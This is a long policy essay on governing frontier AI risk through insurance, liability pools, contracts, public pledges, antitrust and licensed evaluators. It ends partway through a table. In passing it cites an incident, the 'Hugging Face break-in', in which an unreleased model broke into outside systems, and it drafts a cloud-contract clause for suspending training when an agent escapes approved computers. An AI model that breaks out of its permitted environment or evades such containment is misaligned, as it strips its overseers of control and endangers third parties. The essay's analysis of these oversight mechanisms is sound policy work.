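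Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by National Law Review, similarly warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any one insurer, and potentially the whole industry "in the aggregate", has the capacity or expertise to cover. It adds that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible danger in a prospectus, so the warning isn't an estimate of how likely such a loss is. But it agrees with what the insurers say, and Trout's estimate of the industry's capital supports it. Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

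Insurers are especially worried about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay $10 million on average and almost never more than $20 million. If the losses would all come from a fault in one AI model that every business uses, the insurer will still pay $10 million on average, but it has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that an executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but described the shared risk as systemic.

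Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced two optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and advertising injury, which includes defamation, while CG 40 48 leaves cover for bodily injury in place. According to AI Central, the large insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their ordinary liability policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

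By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the count doesn't measure how many policies contain one. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk insurers now cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to avoid those that imposed AI exclusions. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, which may then ask the developer to promise to cover their losses.

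Specialist insurers are filling some of the gap. HSB, part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium businesses in March 2026. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act for customers that can show they followed the Act's governance rules. AIUC and Testudo, both connected with the Lloyd's of London market, also offer AI cover. But Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Either condition could rule out cover for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which an unreleased research model behaved in a way its developer had not intended.

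### Designing the requirement

Legislators first have to decide which developers must carry insurance. California's $500 million revenue threshold would be a poor test, because it would exempt the start-ups least able to pay for harm they cause. A compute threshold would include them, and the required cover could rise with the amount of AI development a company does, so that small companies could afford it. Trout would limit the mandate to a few developers at the frontier. He expects insurers would put little effort into each business if thousands had to insure against every kind of AI error.

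Trout suggests requiring at least $2 billion of cover per developer. Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects few or none to offer more than $500 million without government intervention. At 8 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, or about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reported for the first half of 2026.

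The $160 million premium would depend little on a developer's precautions. In the safeguard example, expected claims on a $2 billion policy are $6 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. Most of the premium would pay the insurer for uncertainty, and a $4 million discount would not persuade a developer to buy a $40 million safeguard. The insurer could instead make the safeguard a condition of cover. A developer that needs insurance to stay in business would then have to buy the safeguard, even though the policy is far below $20 billion. But the insurer would gain only $4 million a year from this condition, so a competitor might win the customer by not requiring the safeguard. This is a strong reason to have a single insurer for catastrophic risk.

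The law must also specify what the policy covers. Insurers normally exclude nuclear harm, acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout would forbid exclusions for infrastructure failures and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The policy should also cover models the developer is still testing. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If someone stole a model in 2027 and used it in an attack in 2030, after the developer had closed, such a policy would pay nothing. The law could therefore require cover to continue for several years. Punitive damages need separate treatment, because states including California and New York don't let insurers pay them.

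An insurance requirement also has to specify which insurers qualify and who sets the premiums. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would not accept captives, because they provide no independent check on the developer. He would also require insurers to have a high rating for financial strength, so that one couldn't win business by charging too little and then fail after an accident. He would let insurers set premiums because they can adjust them faster than a regulator can. A regulator may still need to review premiums if one insurer has a monopoly.

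Finally, legislators must decide who pays for losses above the policy limit. Unlimited liability keeps the developer's own assets at risk. Capping liability makes insurance cheaper but leaves victims or taxpayers to bear losses above the cap. Legislators also need a plan in case no insurer will offer coverage, because otherwise the mandate would in effect ban frontier development. Some supporters would welcome that result because they think a company shouldn't release a model nobody will insure. Trout disagrees and proposes that the government threaten to make insurers form a pool.

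### The nuclear model

The United States faced the same shortage in the 1950s. Utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and limits their liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, and the government initially covered losses above the pool's limit. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's cover with a levy on all operators.

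Each US nuclear plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. With about 95 reactors, this levy can raise roughly $15 billion. An operator pays no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take seven years. Liability is capped at the insurance plus the levy, about $15.5 billion before the surcharge, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation if harm exceeds that. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of the cap in 1978.

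Suppose an accident costs $4 billion. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and operators share the remaining $3.5 billion at about $37 million per reactor. The operator that caused the accident pays the same share per reactor as everyone else, so the levy gives it little extra reason to be careful, though it does give other operators a reason to watch it.

The system has worked well for the accidents so far. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly gave money to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nobody has yet had to use the levy.

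Three Mile Island also shows the limits of insurance, because the plant was insured and the accident still happened. The nuclear industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the accident. Trout considers it unusually effective, but it has always worked alongside a government regulator that can revoke a plant's licence.

A version for AI could use the same layers. Suppose five frontier developers each carry $2 billion of private insurance and each owe a levy of up to $4 billion after an accident at any of them. The insurance of the developer at fault and the five levy payments would provide $22 billion, which would leave $28 billion of a $50 billion accident unpaid if the law capped liability there. In the safeguard example, the developer would save only $12 million a year by buying the safeguard ($4 million on its premium and $8 million on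 its share of the levy), while its four competitors would save $32 million between them. The safeguard costs $40 million and would save the industry $44 million, but the developer wouldn't buy it unless the others could require it to. The levy would therefore need an industry inspection body from the start, or a rule that charged the company at fault a larger share.

The main difficulty is that there are only five developers. Each would need to pay about $3 billion to raise as much as the 95 reactors do, and an accident that turned the public against AI could leave all five with less money when payment was due. The law could require them to deposit money or provide bank guarantees in advance. Deciding who should pay is also harder than it is for nuclear accidents. Under Price-Anderson, the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident. An AI law could likewise make the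 developer pay, but the business using the model may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

Trout notes that the nuclear insurance pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than it was in 1957. This history doesn't suggest that private cover for AI developers will grow quickly.

### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. It would return any surplus to its members, borrow their engineers to assess risks, and pay for research that no member would fund alone. Nuclear operators own a mutual that covers damage to their own plants, and it uses the inspection body's findings when it sets premiums.

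The moral hazard objection is that a careless member passes most of its losses to the others. If five equal members shared a $20 billion loss, the company that caused it would pay only $4 billion. Trout expects members to police one another because they share losses. But they might also agree to keep premiums and standards low, or to hide bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. A mutual of AI developers would need outside directors, a duty to report accidents to the government, and antitrust protection for safety work but not for agreements on prices or release dates.

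Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead of insurers. Suppose a developer's insurer sells $500 million of bonds and puts the money in a separate account. Investors receive high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money and uses it to pay claims. The money is available immediately, and the public can estimate the risk from the interest rate. Alphabet has used such bonds for earthquake insurance, and insurers have sold them for cyberattacks since 2023.

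Investors in these bonds are unlikely to inspect a developer, so the developer has less reason to be careful if the bond pays whatever it owes. Payment could instead depend on something the developer can't easily influence or dispute, such as an official count of deaths. This reduces moral hazard only if the developer doesn't control whether the event happens, and it may leave victims unpaid. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid nothing for a major Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because it hadn't spread across borders in the way the terms required. Investors also like catastrophe bonds because an earthquake rarely affects the rest of their portfolio. An AI disaster could also bring down the technology shares they own, so they would probably demand more interest.

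A government backstop pays for losses above what private insurers cover. Hindustan Times reports that some industry officials want one for AI. After 2001, Congress created a backstop for terrorism insurance. It now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible and charges nothing in advance, although the government can recover some of the money later. A free backstop for AI would subsidise the most dangerous models, because neither the developer nor its insurer would pay for the largest losses.

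The government could charge developers for covering losses above the limit of their private insurance. If private insurance covered the first $20 billion of the $50 billion accident, the expected cost of covering the rest would be $90 million a year without the safeguard and $30 million with it. If the government charged those amounts, the safeguard would save the developer $60 million a year on top of the $40 million saved on private insurance, and the developer would buy it. A fixed fee would add nothing to the saving, because it would be the same with or without the safeguard. Trout considers funds with fixed fees the worst arrangement for moral hazard and gives the example of the US oil spill fund, which depends mainly on a tax on each barrel. To charge according to risk, the government would have to inspect developers itself or rely on someone else's inspections.

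## Contracts and voluntary commitments

A developer's customers, suppliers, lenders and evaluators can set conditions by contract without waiting for legislation. Developers also make public promises in safety policies, essays and joint statements. A contract is usually harder to escape than a public promise, but it mainly protects the parties to it, and most potential victims of a catastrophe are not among them.

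### Testing a promise

The legal value of a promise depends on who can sue if the developer breaks it, what a court would order, and whether the developer can change it without anyone else's consent. Suppose a developer promises a bank, in a paid contract, to test every new model for two months before release. The bank can sue if the developer breaks the promise, and the developer can't shorten the tests without the bank's consent. But a court would normally compensate the bank only for its own loss, which may be zero even if the developer skips the tests and the model then injures other people.

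The contract could set a payment in advance, such as $50 million for each untested release, but US courts won't enforce a payment far larger than any loss the bank could reasonably have expected. The bank could instead ask for an order stopping the release, which courts grant when money would be an inadequate remedy.

If the developer only publishes the promise on its website, nobody has given anything in return for it. A person who reasonably relied on the promise and lost money might still have a claim under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. That claim is weak if the website also says the developer may change its policy.

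### The contracts a developer already has

Business customers mostly want protection from lawsuits. In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, for copyright claims against business customers over a model's output. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous year. If a customer pays $2 million a year and an agent destroys $30 million worth of the customer's records, such a cap leaves the customer with $28 million of the loss.

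The cap doesn't bind outsiders. A hospital harmed by the same agent could sue both companies, and the indemnity would only determine how they split the cost. The National Law Review warns that responsibility becomes divided when a developer, an evaluation firm and a customer each control part of a system, and it advises companies to check their indemnities closely. A large bank could bargain for a higher cap, but that would mostly benefit customers like the bank, whom developers already have commercial reasons to protect.

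Cloud suppliers have more leverage, because most developers can't train a model without rented computers. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account that poses a security risk to others. But the largest developers negotiate their own terms, and some of those terms make it more expensive to stop training. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report on its prospectus quoted by the blog thezvi. Most of the deals are noncancelable. They include $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over ten years, $450 billion is about $11 billion every three months, which Anthropic would owe even if it paused training. It could use some of the idle computers to serve customers, but probably not all of them.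 Chip sellers have less leverage than cloud suppliers, because after delivery they can only withhold the next order.

Lenders can make safety a condition of a loan. Suppose the interest rate on a $10 billion loan rises by half a percentage point unless the developer maintains the $40 million safeguard from the earlier examples. The increase would cost $50 million a year, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But lenders care mainly about repayment, and a developer with enough cash can borrow elsewhere or do without a loan. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi. Early investors can bargain for safety reports or a veto over some decisions, while people who buy shares on the stock market have to accept the terms offered.

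A government agency can write safety terms into a purchase and cancel the contract if the developer breaks them. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment also owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the award. If a developer lied about testing a model it sold for $200 million, and a court found the untested model worthless to the agency, the developer would owe $600 million before penalties. This remedy is far stronger than an ordinary customer's. It helps only if the agency asks for safety terms, and some agencies may prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

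### Promises made in public

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as the first framework of its kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4.

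In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer who had turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge would still struggle to sue, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and her loss would be the difference in pay, not the added danger to the public. GovAI replies that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also means that the original pledge protected the public only while Anthropic was willing to keep it. Anthropic could have strengthened the pledge by contracting with an outside body not to weaken it without, say, a year's notice.

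Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work in a developer's offices. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give such a team "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

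Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and that METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval before they publish.

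Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says binding agreements cover METR's team, so at least part of the pledge is now a contract. But METR would lose little money if Anthropic ended its access early, and METR's main power is to tell the public. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, but it still chooses them. NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

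The White House accord of 29 September covers similar ground for more companies. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits the companies to these steps "regardless of whether this is required". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy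 test and still comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. It would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to later agreements. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and if several developers were about equally advanced, it could easily conclude that none was.

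The windfall clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is a contract under which a developer agrees to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large, for example more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. If world output were $120 trillion, that threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A developer with $1.5 trillion in profit would owe $60 billion under a clause that took 20 percent of profit above the threshold. Signing costs little today because such profits seem remote. A charity named in the contract could sue for the money, but the developer might avoid paying by moving its profits to an affiliate that hadn't signed. The clause is meant to share the gains from AI, so it does little to prevent accidents.

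| Promise | Who could sue on it? | Likely remedy | Can the developer change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Probably nobody | None | Yes, and it did |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | METR | Small damages, or possibly an order restoring access | Not without breaching it, unless the agreement allows changes |
| OpenAI's pledge to host evaluators | Nobody, until it signs a contract with one | None | Yes |
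| White House accord | Nobody | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Probably nobody | None | Yes |
| Windfall clause | The beneficiary named in the contract | Payment of the agreed share | No, if the contract rules it out |

Unenforceable promises can still influence competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluator pledge is consistent with this. But competition for staff can only spread practices that a leading company is willing to adopt, and thezvi considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

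### How a public promise gains legal force

Consumer protection law can punish a company whose conduct contradicts its public statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes such conduct as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that the FTC could use this power to enforce the safety pledges that seven AI companies made at the White House in 2023, and that states have almost identical powers. California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company misled the public about its testing, will show how well this kind of enforcement works.

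The theory has limits. TechFreedom (2026), a group that campaigns against technology regulation, argues that the FTC's power over deception reaches only commercial speech. A claim on a sales page that evaluators have checked a model is clearly commercial, while a chief executive's essay about human extinction may not be. The FTC can also usually seek large penalties only if a company breaks an existing order against it. Above all, a company that openly announces a new policy and then follows it hasn't deceived anyone about what it will do next. Consumer law would have punished Anthropic for secretly ignoring its pledge to pause, but it probably doesn't stop the company from publicly withdrawing the pledge.

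Securities law protects investors in a similar way, and the sums can be much larger. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares after stating in its prospectus that evaluators have full access to its models, and the shares fall 10 percent below the offer price when investors learn that it had denied the evaluators access. The investors could claim up to $5 billion, less any part of the fall that the developer proves had another cause. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague statements such as "we put safety first", which gives companies a reason to make only vague promises.

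A prospectus also has to describe risks. The State of AI describes why this is hard for a developer whose staff think its product could be catastrophic. If the company repeats their warnings, plaintiffs' lawyers can quote them, but if it plays down the danger, its own researchers may contradict it publicly. However, investors can recover only their financial losses, and they might gain from a risk that falls mostly on other people.

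A statute can penalize a developer for breaking its own promises. If a large frontier developer breaks the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But developers can weaken the framework if they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. The maximum penalty is also much smaller than the $40 million cost of a two-month delay in the first section's example. A stronger law would raise the penalty and require notice before a developer weakens its framework, so that regulators have time to object.

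### Agreements between rivals

Developers could avoid losing business to faster rivals by agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those whose only purpose is to limit output, as illegal without considering any justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

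Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, and that safety reasons would then be unlikely to justify it. Developers would face less antitrust risk if they invested jointly in research but each set their own timetable. Hosting evaluators carries even less risk because a company can do it alone. However, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. No court has decided the question for AI.

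An agreement to spend a set share on safety raises the same issue less obviously. Suppose four developers agree to devote at least 10 percent of their computing power to safety. A developer that had spent 4 percent would have to move another 6 percent from other work, and a customer could claim that this delayed better products. One that had spent 14 percent might cut back to 10 percent because its rivals now accept that figure. Clubic reports that European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion in a similar case, in which the companies had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement between developers should therefore set a minimum, leave everyone free to exceed it, and have developers send their spending figures to an outside accountant instead of to each other. A minimum set by law avoids most of the problem, because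 companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other.

Existing antitrust exemptions help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and limits damages for ventures that notify the government. It generally doesn't cover promises to restrict a member's separate research, which is what a slowdown involves. The Justice Department can also review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to sue, but its answer doesn't stop a state or private company from suing. In 2014, federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing safety information, though not necessarily for agreements on the pace of development or release dates. The agencies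 withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* notes.

Only Congress could give developers firm protection for a joint slowdown, and the companies disagreed about whether they needed any. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company didn't need a waiver and had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. The two positions are compatible if the companies only talk, but an agreement to limit training would go much further than talking. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*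 (Koenig, 2026).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Both criticisms, reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, are good reasons to keep an exemption narrow. Congress could limit it to named safety measures, require government officials to attend the meetings, exclude prices and customers, and end it after two years. In his November essay, Amodei instead proposes setting speed limits in legislation, which would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

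### A clause for suspending compute

Suppose a developer rents computers under a ten-year, $110 billion contract, about the size of Anthropic's with Amazon. It pays roughly $30 million a day and uses a third of the computers for training and testing. A suspension clause might contain these terms:

1. **Trigger.** A named evaluator reports that an agent has entered a computer outside an approved list, and the developer doesn't show within an hour that it has stopped the agent.
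2. **Suspension.** The supplier may then shut off the computers used for training and testing. Computers that serve customers keep running unless the agent is using them.
3. **Payment.** The developer keeps paying during the suspension.
4. **Protection from lawsuits.** The supplier and evaluator owe no damages if they acted in good faith.
5. **Restart.** The supplier restores service when the evaluator confirms that the agent is contained. If they disagree with the developer, an arbitrator decides within 48 hours.
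6. **Other suppliers.** The developer may not move the suspended work elsewhere and must include the same clause in its other computing contracts.

The supplier may decide not to suspend service. The third term keeps payments going during a suspension because the supplier would otherwise lose $100 million over ten days. But the supplier also wants the developer to renew, and it may own part of the company. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. News of an escaped agent could cost a supplier with such a stake far more than $100 million. Changing "may" to "must", so that the contract requires the supplier to suspend service, would help, especially if the evaluator could enforce the requirement in court.

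The developer would be paying $10 million a day for idle machines during a suspension, so it has a strong reason to dispute the trigger. It might argue that the outside computer was on the approved list, or that an engineer had sent the agent there. The Hugging Face break-in lasted about two and a half days, so a suspension that had to wait for the dispute to be resolved could easily come too late. If the suspension came first, a false alarm that took the evaluator a day to clear would cost the developer $10 million. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to risk imposing that cost.

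The developer could also restart the work on another supplier's computers if it had kept a copy of the model. The sixth term forbids this, but the second supplier never agreed to that term and may not know about the suspension. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to refuse the work could face an antitrust claim for boycotting a customer. The developer therefore has to sign the clause with each supplier separately. Even with those clauses in place, the suspension wouldn't stop an agent that had already copied its model to a computer elsewhere. A developer that trains on its own computers, as Google does, has no outside supplier to shut them off.

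## Licensed private evaluators

An evaluator that works for a developer by agreement, as METR does at Anthropic, loses its access if the developer ends the agreement. Legislatures can give evaluators a stronger position by licensing them and requiring developers to hire one. The government then supervises the evaluators instead of testing every model itself. The licensing system fails if evaluators earn more by overlooking problems than by finding them.

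### The regulatory market

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, without prescribing how to achieve it.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome.
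3. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules, but they can choose which one.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and revokes the licences of those that fail.

England and Wales regulate lawyers in a similar way. A public board oversees several approved regulators, and some law firms can choose among them.

Suppose the government wants each developer to have at most a 0.1 percent chance per year of a $50 billion accident. One private regulator requires its clients to buy the $40 million safeguard from the earlier examples. A competing regulator invents monitoring software that works equally well for $25 million, and developers switch to it. A government rule that named the $40 million safeguard would have prevented the switch. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce many such inventions. Private regulators can also pay engineers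 more than a government agency usually can.

The fourth step is much harder for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. If five developers each have a 0.1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of ten years without one is 95 percent. If a lax regulator lets the risk stay at 0.3 percent, the chance is still 86 percent. The government therefore can't rely on catastrophes to identify lax private regulators. It has to look at smaller failures, such as agents leaving a test environment, and repeat some of the tests itself.

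### Trading liability for certification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private certifiers to write safety standards and audit developers against them. A developer that chose to join and met the standards would receive a safe harbour from tort suits over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceived the certifier. The government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

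The safe harbour would cover a criminal's use of a model in a cyberattack, a case in which American courts may disagree about whether the developer is liable. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer misused the model.

The table shows how the trade affects the $40 million safeguard, which cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent. In this example, the accident would result from a customer's misuse, 30 percent of claims succeed, and a certifier charges $3 million a year. A strict certifier requires the safeguard and a lax one doesn't.

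| Developer's choice | Safeguard and fee | Expected damages | Total yearly cost | Expected harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No certificate, no safeguard | $0 | $45 million | $45 million | $150 million |
| No certificate, with safeguard | $40 million | $15 million | $55 million | $50 million |
| Strict certificate, complete safe harbour | $43 million | $0 | $43 million | $50 million |
| Strict certificate that halves successful claims | $43 million | $7.5 million | $50.5 million | $50 million |
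| Lax certificate, complete safe harbour | $3 million | $0 | $3 million | $150 million |

Without certification, the developer skips the safeguard because that saves it $10 million. If a strict certifier's approval gives it a complete safe harbour, the developer adopts the safeguard, and expected harm falls by $100 million a year. Partial protection isn't worth the price of a strict certificate in this example. But if even one lax certifier has a licence, the developer will pay it $3 million for a certificate instead, leaving victims without the safeguard or a legal claim.

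A safe harbour also removes the incentive to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a second safeguard costs $5 million and halves the remaining risk. A developer that victims can sue would save at least $7.5 million by buying it, while a fully protected developer would save nothing.

Ball doubts that judges and juries, deciding one lawsuit at a time, will produce sensible rules for a technology that changes quickly. Certifiers could update their standards every few months, and developers would know what standards they had to meet. This is a good argument for letting courts consider a certificate as evidence of care, but a weaker one for immunity, because certifiers can overlook a danger just as regulators can. A complete safe harbour would also reduce the demand for insurance.

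### What legislatures have adopted

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill under which private organisations would certify AI systems, and certification might protect developers in civil suits. By June 2026, lawmakers had replaced this arrangement with a seven-member state commission that would write standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations opposed that version too.

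Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more modest law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation. Applicants will have to show their expertise, methods and independence. Developers don't have to hire a verification organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified in the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Either side can show the jury an audit that helps its case.

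Newsom signed a companion bill, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), on the same day. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law contains no safe harbour and doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and no other California law has so far required frontier developers to have one. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

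Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the Illinois law, SB 315, with those of California and New York and finds that only Illinois requires an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first crosses those thresholds, a developer must have an independent audit every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but not a licence.

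The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's duties, including following its own published safety framework. If the framework requires a test for bioweapons every six months, the auditor can find that the developer missed one, but need not decide whether six months is often enough. The audit provisions don't protect the developer from tort suits. They don't help victims sue either, because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, only the state attorney general can enforce the Act.

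The federal bill comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of duty based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The lower level would cover many well-funded start-ups that Illinois exempts.

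The bill sets a test for these organisations to apply: a developer's precautions must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak for a very useful model. A model that produces $10 billion of benefits a year and creates $150 million of expected harm would pass even if its developer omitted a $40 million safeguard that would prevent $100 million of that harm. A better test would also require every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

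The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators a broad safe harbour but give developers none. The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk, which would probably displace the Illinois audit. California's register could survive, since its duties fall on auditors. The bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, which should include ordinary tort law.

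| Measure | Who must hire an evaluator? | What does the evaluator check? | Safe harbour for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
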